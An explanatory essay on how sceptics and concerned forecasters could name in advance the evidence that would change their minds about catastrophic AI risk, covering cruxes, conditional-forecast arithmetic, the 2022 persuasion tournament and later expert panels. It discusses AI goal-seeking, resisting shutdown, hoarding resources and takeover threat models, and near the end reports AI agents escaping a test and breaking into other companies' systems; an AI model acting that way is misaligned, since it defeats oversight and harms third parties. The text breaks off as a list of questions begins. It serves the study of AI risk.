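# What would change a sceptic's mind about catastrophic AI risk: cruxes, dated predictions and commitments made in advance

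## What sceptics doubt, and what it means to name evidence in advance

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on the scale of a great war or a severe pandemic, or worse. The worst case is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who puts it at effectively zero.

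Researchers who study this dispute call people with low estimates of the risk sceptics and people with high estimates concerned. For their March 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited sceptics who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists who had proved accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments. Someone who gives a low estimate may still take the risk seriously. One of these sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

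Argument alone has persuaded few people to switch sides on catastrophic AI risk. Since 2022, forecasters, researchers and commentators on both sides have therefore tried to write down in advance which events would change their minds. To do this well, sceptics have to know which part of the case for catastrophe they reject.

### The argument in four steps

The case for catastrophic AI risk has four steps: very capable AI arrives, it acquires harmful aims or people with harmful aims use it, it is able to do enormous damage, and society fails to stop it.

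*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates two main routes through these steps. On the misuse route, AI gives small groups the expert knowledge they need to build biological or chemical weapons. As a sign that this is possible, Swoboda and colleagues cite a drug-design system that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents.

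The other route does not require anyone to intend harm. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal an AI ends up with, some intermediate goals will help it achieve that goal, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goal unchanged. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. If the AI can also improve its own abilities, it may become far more capable than people before they notice that its goal is wrong. It would then have both a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so.

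Every step has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, so the probabilities multiply, and one strong doubt is enough to keep the total low. Suppose a sceptic gives a 90% chance that capable AI arrives this century, 50% that harmful aims or misuse follow, 0.4% that the AI could then do existential damage, and 50% that society fails to prevent it (the numbers are invented). The product is 0.09%. If capable AI arrived and showed harmful aims, both beyond dispute, the sceptic's estimate would rise only to 0.2%. Evidence that instead raised the chance of existential damage from 0.4% to 20%, with the other original numbers unchanged, would raise the estimate to 4.5%. The calculation assumes that evidence about one step doesn't affect the others, which is seldom quite true, but it explains why people can watch a frightening demonstration together and still disagree as much as before.

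Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who criticise the sceptics in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the idea that breaking any one link removes the danger. They argue that a perfectly obedient machine in the wrong hands would still be a disaster. This is a fair correction to the multiplication, which a sceptic has to do once for each route to catastrophe before adding the results.

### Which step a sceptic doubts

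Some sceptics doubt that very capable AI will arrive soon enough to matter. Field surveyed 111 researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those he had emailed, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. (He defined it as AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists.) Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect older versions of this doubt, including the comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Measured progress can answer it, as can timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. This doubt goes out of date faster than any of the others, and Field's respondents answered no later than January 2025. But a timeline doesn't establish how dangerous the AI will be. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited had other reasons for doubt, since they gave a median chance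 of 90% that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

A second group accepts that AI will be powerful but doubts that it will have goals of its own. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. Faster progress on benchmarks should not change these people's minds. They would have reason to reconsider if a system deceived its operators, hoarded resources or resisted shutdown when nobody had told it to. Doubts about misuse call for different evidence, namely what people with bad intentions have tried to do with AI and how far they got.

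Others think the damage would be hard to do. Killing everybody is difficult, and an AI that depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs would cut off its own supplies by doing so. Swoboda and colleagues trace this argument to Blake Richards and co-authors, who held in 2023 that a takeover would first require a fully automated economy. The evidence to watch for is therefore mostly outside AI laboratories, such as factories and supply chains that run without human labour, or proof that AI removes the last practical obstacles to a pandemic weapon.

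Finally, a sceptic may accept all this but trust people to step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, although by 2023 he was warning of existential danger, chiefly from misuse. Of Field's respondents, 35% agreed that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from checkpoints. They find it plausible for decisions people make before a superintelligence exists but weak for later ones, since a system much better than people at planning and persuasion would probably find a way to avoid being switched off. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report a milder version from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in large ones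 and people will learn from the small failures. This can be checked after each serious incident by looking at whether companies and governments fixed the cause or only treated the symptoms.

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups disagreed on much the same questions: how long AI will take to far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing all humans would stay difficult, and how well society will respond.

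Most sceptics hold more than one of these doubts. In Field's data, people who believe AIs will be mere tools also tend to believe that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The first two beliefs fit together because a system without goals has no motive to resist being turned off. A convincing case of an AI resisting shutdown unprompted would therefore be evidence against both, while a new record in mathematics might not bear on either.

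Some objections could not be answered by any such event. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased or intrusive systems. This is a claim about priorities, and a person can make it whatever they think the probability of catastrophe is. *Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in podcast debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasts are useful for the factual premises and often for the causal ones. Two people who disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, or about how much the distant future matters, will still disagree once the outcome of every forecast is known.

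### The terms, with a cracked wall

Suppose Clara and Tom have inherited a house with a crack in one wall. Clara thinks the foundations are sinking and puts the chance that they will need major work within ten years at 60%. Tom puts it at 10%, because old houses crack, and he would like to plaster over it and sell. They ask each other what would change their minds, rather than arguing about clay soils for months.

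A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger disputed question. Tom's crux is whether the crack grows over the winter. If it does, he will put the chance of major work at 64%, and if it does not, at 4%. These figures are *conditional forecasts*, which are the probabilities a person gives to one event assuming that another has or has not happened.

Clara would go to 78% if the crack grows and to 18% if it stays as it is. Either answer would therefore move one of them past even odds to the other's side, which makes the growth of the crack a *double crux*, a question whose answer could change either party's mind. It is also a *convergent crux*, a question whose answer they can expect to bring them closer together. They are 50 points apart today and would be 14 points apart in the spring, whether or not the crack grows. A *divergent crux* is a question whose answer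 they can expect to move them further apart.

"Does the crack grow?" is still too vague, because plaster moves with the weather and Tom could dismiss a tiny change. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for when, by whom and on what evidence a prediction is judged true or false. Clara and Tom agree that a surveyor will fix a gauge across the crack on 1 November and read it on 1 April, and that widening of more than one millimetre will count as growth.

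Tom also names a *red flag*, an event that would raise his estimate a great deal, however unlikely he thinks it is. If the surveyor found that a leaking drain had washed the soil out from under the wall, Tom would raise his estimate to 95%. But he gives that a 1% chance, and if the drain is sound, his estimate falls only from 10% to about 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that people discussing AI often say "crux" when they mean a red flag. They searched instead for questions that would matter most in expectation, weighting the size of each change of mind by its likelihood, and built measures of a crux's strength on that basis.

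A *pre-commitment* is a statement, made before the evidence arrives, of how one will respond to it in belief, money or action. Tom signs a note saying that if the measurement is above one millimetre, he will accept the 64% and pay half the cost of new foundations. Clara agrees in writing to accept the plaster and the sale if it is one millimetre or less.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea of naming evidence in advance goes back to Karl Popper's principle of falsifiability. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that some possible observation would contradict it. People disagree about whether forecasts of AI doom meet that standard. Asking sceptics to name a crux places a milder version of this demand on them, since an observation may shift a probability without refuting anything.

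Popper's principle concerns the logic of theories and doesn't describe how people react to unwelcome results. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she set a test for him and he lost. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

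His explanation matters for anyone who writes down a crux. Before the result, a person reasons forward from the theory, sees no way to reach the adversary's prediction, and agrees that the test is fair. Once the result is known, the person can work backward from it to a slightly amended theory, which is much easier. So people break such agreements in good faith, believing that their only mistake was to think the test was fair.

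Kahneman's remedy, which he promoted from 2001, was adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design the research together, usually with a mediator whom both trust. Under the protocol he worked out with the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers, the mediator keeps careful records, and both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may propose a further experiment once the results are in.

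Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the superforecasters, adopted the method and applied it to AI in a study he co-wrote with Rosenberg and colleagues. In its present form, each side first describes the other's view fairly, and then the two agree on the kinds of data that would require each to change its mind. The record elsewhere is a little better than Kahneman's experience suggests. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars in 13 such projects, nearly all in the social sciences. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Only people who had finished or nearly finished a project replied, so the figures probably overstate how well the method works.

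Double crux is a method from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about. The person who believes A would give it up if B proved false, and the person who denies A would accept it if B proved true. CFAR's example is a disagreement over whether pupils should wear school uniforms. It may depend on a disagreement over whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge one another by their clothes, which could be studied. The two people start by defining terms and finding specific cases. Each then looks for cruxes alone before they compare lists. When they have a candidate, both imagine learning they were wrong about it and check whether they would really change their minds about A.

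CFAR counts finding a shared crux, B, as progress even before anyone knows whether B is true, because both people now agree that their disagreement depends on it. It also admits that some people have no single crux. They may have eight reasons for their view, any five of which would be enough to support it. A sceptic who doubts three of the four steps in the case for catastrophe is in that position, so an accurate list of their cruxes would have to name combinations of events.

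### The arithmetic of a changed mind

Conditional forecasts have to fit together. Tom gives a 10% chance that the crack will grow. Weight his two later estimates by how likely he thinks each is, and the result is 0.10 × 64% + 0.90 × 4% = 10%, which is where he stands now. In general, for a larger question U and a crux C:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

The changes of mind a person expects must average to zero. If the right-hand side were greater than the left, Tom would already expect the evidence to raise his estimate on average, and he would have no reason to wait for it before raising the estimate himself.

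The rule also holds for small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, or 1% after rounding. The rise is larger than the fall because the crux is less likely to happen than not. A sceptic who lists five developments that would cause alarm, but none whose absence would lower the estimate even slightly, has not accounted for the chance that they don't happen.

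Clara and Tom could expect to end up closer whatever the gauge showed only because they disagreed about how likely growth was. She gave it a 70% chance and he gave it 10%. If they had agreed on that chance, the average gap between them after the reading would have had to equal the gap before it, so if one result narrowed the gap, the other would have widened it.

The rule also limits how likely people can think it is that their estimate will rise sharply. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% today cannot give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or higher. If they gave that a 20% chance, it alone would contribute at least 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% to their present estimate, twice the whole of it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, states the general rule that nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their probability ever rising x-fold. The philosopher David Thorstad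 once put the risk at one in five million. At that estimate, he could give at most a one in ten thousand chance to ever seeing evidence that took him above 0.2%. The same limit applies in reverse to people who are nearly certain of doom. At 99.99%, they should give no more than a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

A coherent person can often guess which way new evidence will probably move their estimate, but they cannot expect it to move in either direction on average. A voter who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the morning paper to raise that to 100%, with a 1% chance that it falls to zero. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, gave Carlsmith an example closer to AI. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. One mile ahead, there will be a sign on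 the bank if the river is safe. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and become more worried, but your estimate will then rise only to 10%.

Many sceptics think capable AI is likely but catastrophe is still unlikely. They should expect their worry to grow somewhat as the AI arrives, by an amount that depends on their earlier estimates. A sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of capable AI at 50% may go to 0.2% when it arrives. One who goes to 5% has either learned something surprising about the steps between capable AI and catastrophe or never believed the 0.1%.

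Carlsmith is mainly concerned with people of that last kind, who can foresee being more worried later but have not yet raised their estimates. He counts himself among them. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing one by the other gives about 8%, so his numbers implied that if such AI arrived, he should be roughly 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would not feel that confident, and soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks the problem is that a distant danger stays abstract. He imagines somebody who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still a hypothetical model, will be frighteningly clever, and who would put the chance of doom at 50% on seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise. That person's estimate today should be 42%, but with no such model in sight, they may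 well say 10%.

The point applies to some familiar sceptical positions. One is that the risk is below one in a thousand until the argument appears in a leading scientific journal. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, the estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

Carlsmith accepts that future alarm can be mistaken. A man with a phobia of flying knows that his estimate of the chance of a crash will soar once he is on board, and he should ignore this when he books the ticket. Thorstad doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense, and Carlsmith agrees that very small probabilities are brittle, because few people who give one have worked out what they would say in every possible future. He therefore warns against keeping a new estimate low to stay consistent with an old one. Someone who said 0.1% last year and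 now believes 10% should say "oops" and use the 10%.

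## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the expert panels that followed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, made the first large attempt to have both sides answer the same set of dated questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and his colleagues proposed a new kind of forecasting tournament, arguing that debates about the distant future stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

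The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related dangers. The 172 questions ranged from human extinction by 2100 to the cost of green hydrogen in 2024.

Karger describes the tournament's design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' predictions. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million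 words. Teammates voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes.

### Scoring a forecast for 2100

For questions due by 2030, the organisers could compare each forecast with what happened. For later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divide forecasters with good records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. Nobody knows the true answer, but each forecaster expects the other group to try hard to work it out, so the best way to predict that group's median is to do the same.

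This method can go wrong. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win money only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any shared answer wins, so they might all settle on zero. But if Anna always does the modelling, and the other two know that somebody in the group does, they can win only by answering 500 million. The method therefore depends on recruiting some people who will always do the modelling, and on the others believing that such people are in the group.

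A forecaster who thinks the others are biased also has a reason to report the biased answer they expect from them instead of the one they believe. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that people with strong records shouldn't expect bias from one another, but that assumption is harder to rely on in a tournament where each side thought the other badly mistaken. The organisers reduced the problem by asking participants for both their own forecast and a prediction of what other experts and superforecasters would say. Only the prediction counted towards the reciprocal score, so the organisers had to trust participants to give their own forecasts honestly.

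The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from questions with known answers. In a randomised experiment, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with neither incentive. No experiment has shown that reciprocal scoring improves forecasts about events eighty years away.

### What the two groups predicted

The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant AI reducing the human population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts:

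| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

These figures come from 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts. The experts' estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, so the superforecasters weren't simply giving lower numbers for every risk. Despite their low estimates for AI, the superforecasters, like the experts, gave it the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

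Superforecasters and experts disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. Superforecasters expected an advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2060, and experts expected one by 2046. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament shows that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what would happen after artificial general intelligence arrived, rather than when it would arrive. The organisers asked participants to assume that such AI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table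 because fewer people answered this survey.) The gap between the two groups therefore grew from about two percentage points to five.

Participants with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk, which offers sceptics some support. The median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts together. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Anyone whose opinion is close to the majority's will also score well just by assuming that other people agree.

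A separate survey asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, between the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and experts (3%). After the organisers showed them eight or ten rare events with their true odds, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest odds that were left. They may have meant only "very unlikely" each time. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much of the difference between those two groups reflects different beliefs about AI.

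### Why so few people moved

In their private first forecasts, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Their final forecasts were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, almost entirely because the experts lowered their forecast. The experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence. The participants had been talking to one another, so their forecasts weren't independent, and news about AI during those months may also have moved them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

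The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Both findings fit this explanation, but the difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts would also appear if they sincerely expected the trouble to start later.

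Several participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the institute's July 2023 announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. The same person had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements, because comment threads seemed ill-suited to such complicated subjects.

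Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 review of the results by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes at length Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over dozens of questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had one success, with a participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, the participant thought the problem might be solvable, though McCluskey guessed that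 the participant had other, similar doubts.

McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a grave danger, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement gave the drop-out rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real. If they were typical of those who stayed away, the superforecasters' median risk estimate would have been lower had everybody taken part.

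The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers, which suggests that the timing doesn't explain the superforecasters' low forecasts. Alexander did lower his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction after reading the results, from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still far above both groups' forecasts.

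### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute published the scores that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had underestimated AI. The clearest example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, had publicly disagreed about how likely such a result was. Tournament participants had also forecast it, along with scores on three standard AI tests. This is the probability that each group had given to what happened:

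| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, although they too had thought each outcome less likely than not. They gave the Olympiad outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent evidence, when all four depended on how quickly the same kind of AI improved.

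Forecasters were wrong about climate technology as well as AI, expecting more progress than there was. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what experts had.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that it beat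 the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

Both sides can cite these scores. Concerned readers can argue that superforecasters underestimated AI when they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so their 0.38% for extinction is probably too low as well. Sceptics can answer that superforecasters have long records of accuracy on other subjects and matched the experts overall in this tournament. Both arguments assume that accuracy over three years is a good guide to accuracy about 2100.

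The institute tested whether accuracy was related to concern about long-run risks by sorting participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing their estimates of those risks. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, and the correlations between accuracy and belief in the various risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor the concerned can therefore use these scores to dismiss the other side as bad forecasters.

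This doesn't prove that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to the long run. The 38 questions covered carbon capture and bioweapons as well as AI. When Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their short-run forecasts hardly differed, so the outcomes couldn't show that one side had been right. In 2024, before the results were in, he called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of outcomes to settle the matter. He explained that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning.

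The Olympiad result is also mainly evidence about whether very capable AI will arrive, which is the first step in the case for catastrophe. Most superforecasters already expected such AI this century.

More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the fear of AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others concern the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services.

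### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament recorded opinion at one moment, just before AI became a common topic of conversation. To track changes in opinion, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. The rest qualified through their results on a public forecasting site.

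The panel soon underestimated AI again. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the fifteen problems, reaching 33% about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. With so few problems, the exact score depends partly on luck.

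The eighth wave ran in April and May 2026, and the institute published the results on 2 June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date for it was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047.

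A question that 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both 2025 and 2026 shows whether they changed their minds, which those dates can't. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the two groups. Over the nine months between answers, 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% came down by more than a point.

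Superforecasters also expected faster near-term progress than experts did. They predicted that by 2028 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability, while experts predicted 2030.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth wave, covers danger, which the results above do not measure. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. The causes they most often expected were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A superforecaster can therefore think AI is likely to cause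 serious harm and still doubt that it will kill a tenth of humanity.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe on that larger scale under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. A sceptic could write down a similar pair of conditional forecasts today.

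But the difference between the slow and rapid figures may not be the danger that speed itself adds. In their work on reciprocal scoring, Karger, Monrad and colleagues give an example from the pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government orders people to wear them, because governments are most likely to do so when an outbreak is already bad. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. The panellists did think speed was dangerous, and in their written comments optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe could kill so many people.

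Another question from the same wave nearly resolved early. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

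### Which comparisons with 2022 hold up

In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, the median LEAP expert gave 10%, even if progress is rapid. The definitions of catastrophe are nearly the same, but the figures differ in two other ways that make them hard to compare. The 12% came from about 30 people, many of whom had belonged to communities where AI risk was a familiar worry, while the LEAP experts are a larger and more varied group. The 2022 figure also covered every possible future, whereas the LEAP figures each assume a particular speed of progress. The change from 12% to 10% therefore doesn't show whether any individual became more or less worried.

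The timelines can't be compared directly either. Superforecasters' central date for advanced AI was 2060 in the tournament and 2047 in LEAP, but the tournament defined advanced AI by a list of abilities, while LEAP defined it by performance at work and cost. LEAP's date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that its standard has been met. Superforecasters may well have brought their expectations forward by years, as the repeated question about AI's importance suggests, but the thirteen-year difference doesn't measure how far.

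Even within LEAP, what a forecast means can depend on how the question is worded. One early question asked what percentage of panellists would decide, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A prediction that 20% will choose "rapid" is different from a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. The institute revised its first report after a reader pointed out the confusion.

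Other surveys count much smaller events as catastrophes. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, included any loss of more than $100 billion, as well as any event that killed more than a million people. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but the broader definition means these estimates can't be compared directly with LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030.

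The institute now also uses AI models as forecasters. In September 2026 it introduced the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (2026), a dashboard on which several leading models estimate each week the chance of catastrophes from AI and other causes. Each model does its own web search, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. They can answer hundreds of questions without the fatigue and dropout that affect human panels.

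In support of the idea, the institute notes that the best models are approaching superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, a test it created. Epoch AI says the test takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Strong results on it are evidence of skill at short-range forecasting, which in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to people's views of the long-run danger. Comparisons over time will need care here too, because switching to newer models could change the estimates even if the outlook stayed the same.

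## Whether the warning signs named in 2023 have appeared

In spring 2023, the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues estimated how likely certain events were by 2030, and how each event would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. That deadline is still four years away. But in summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. Several of the study's questions were about this kind of event.

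These are five of the questions that matter most to sceptics, whose median estimate of the risk began at 0.1%:

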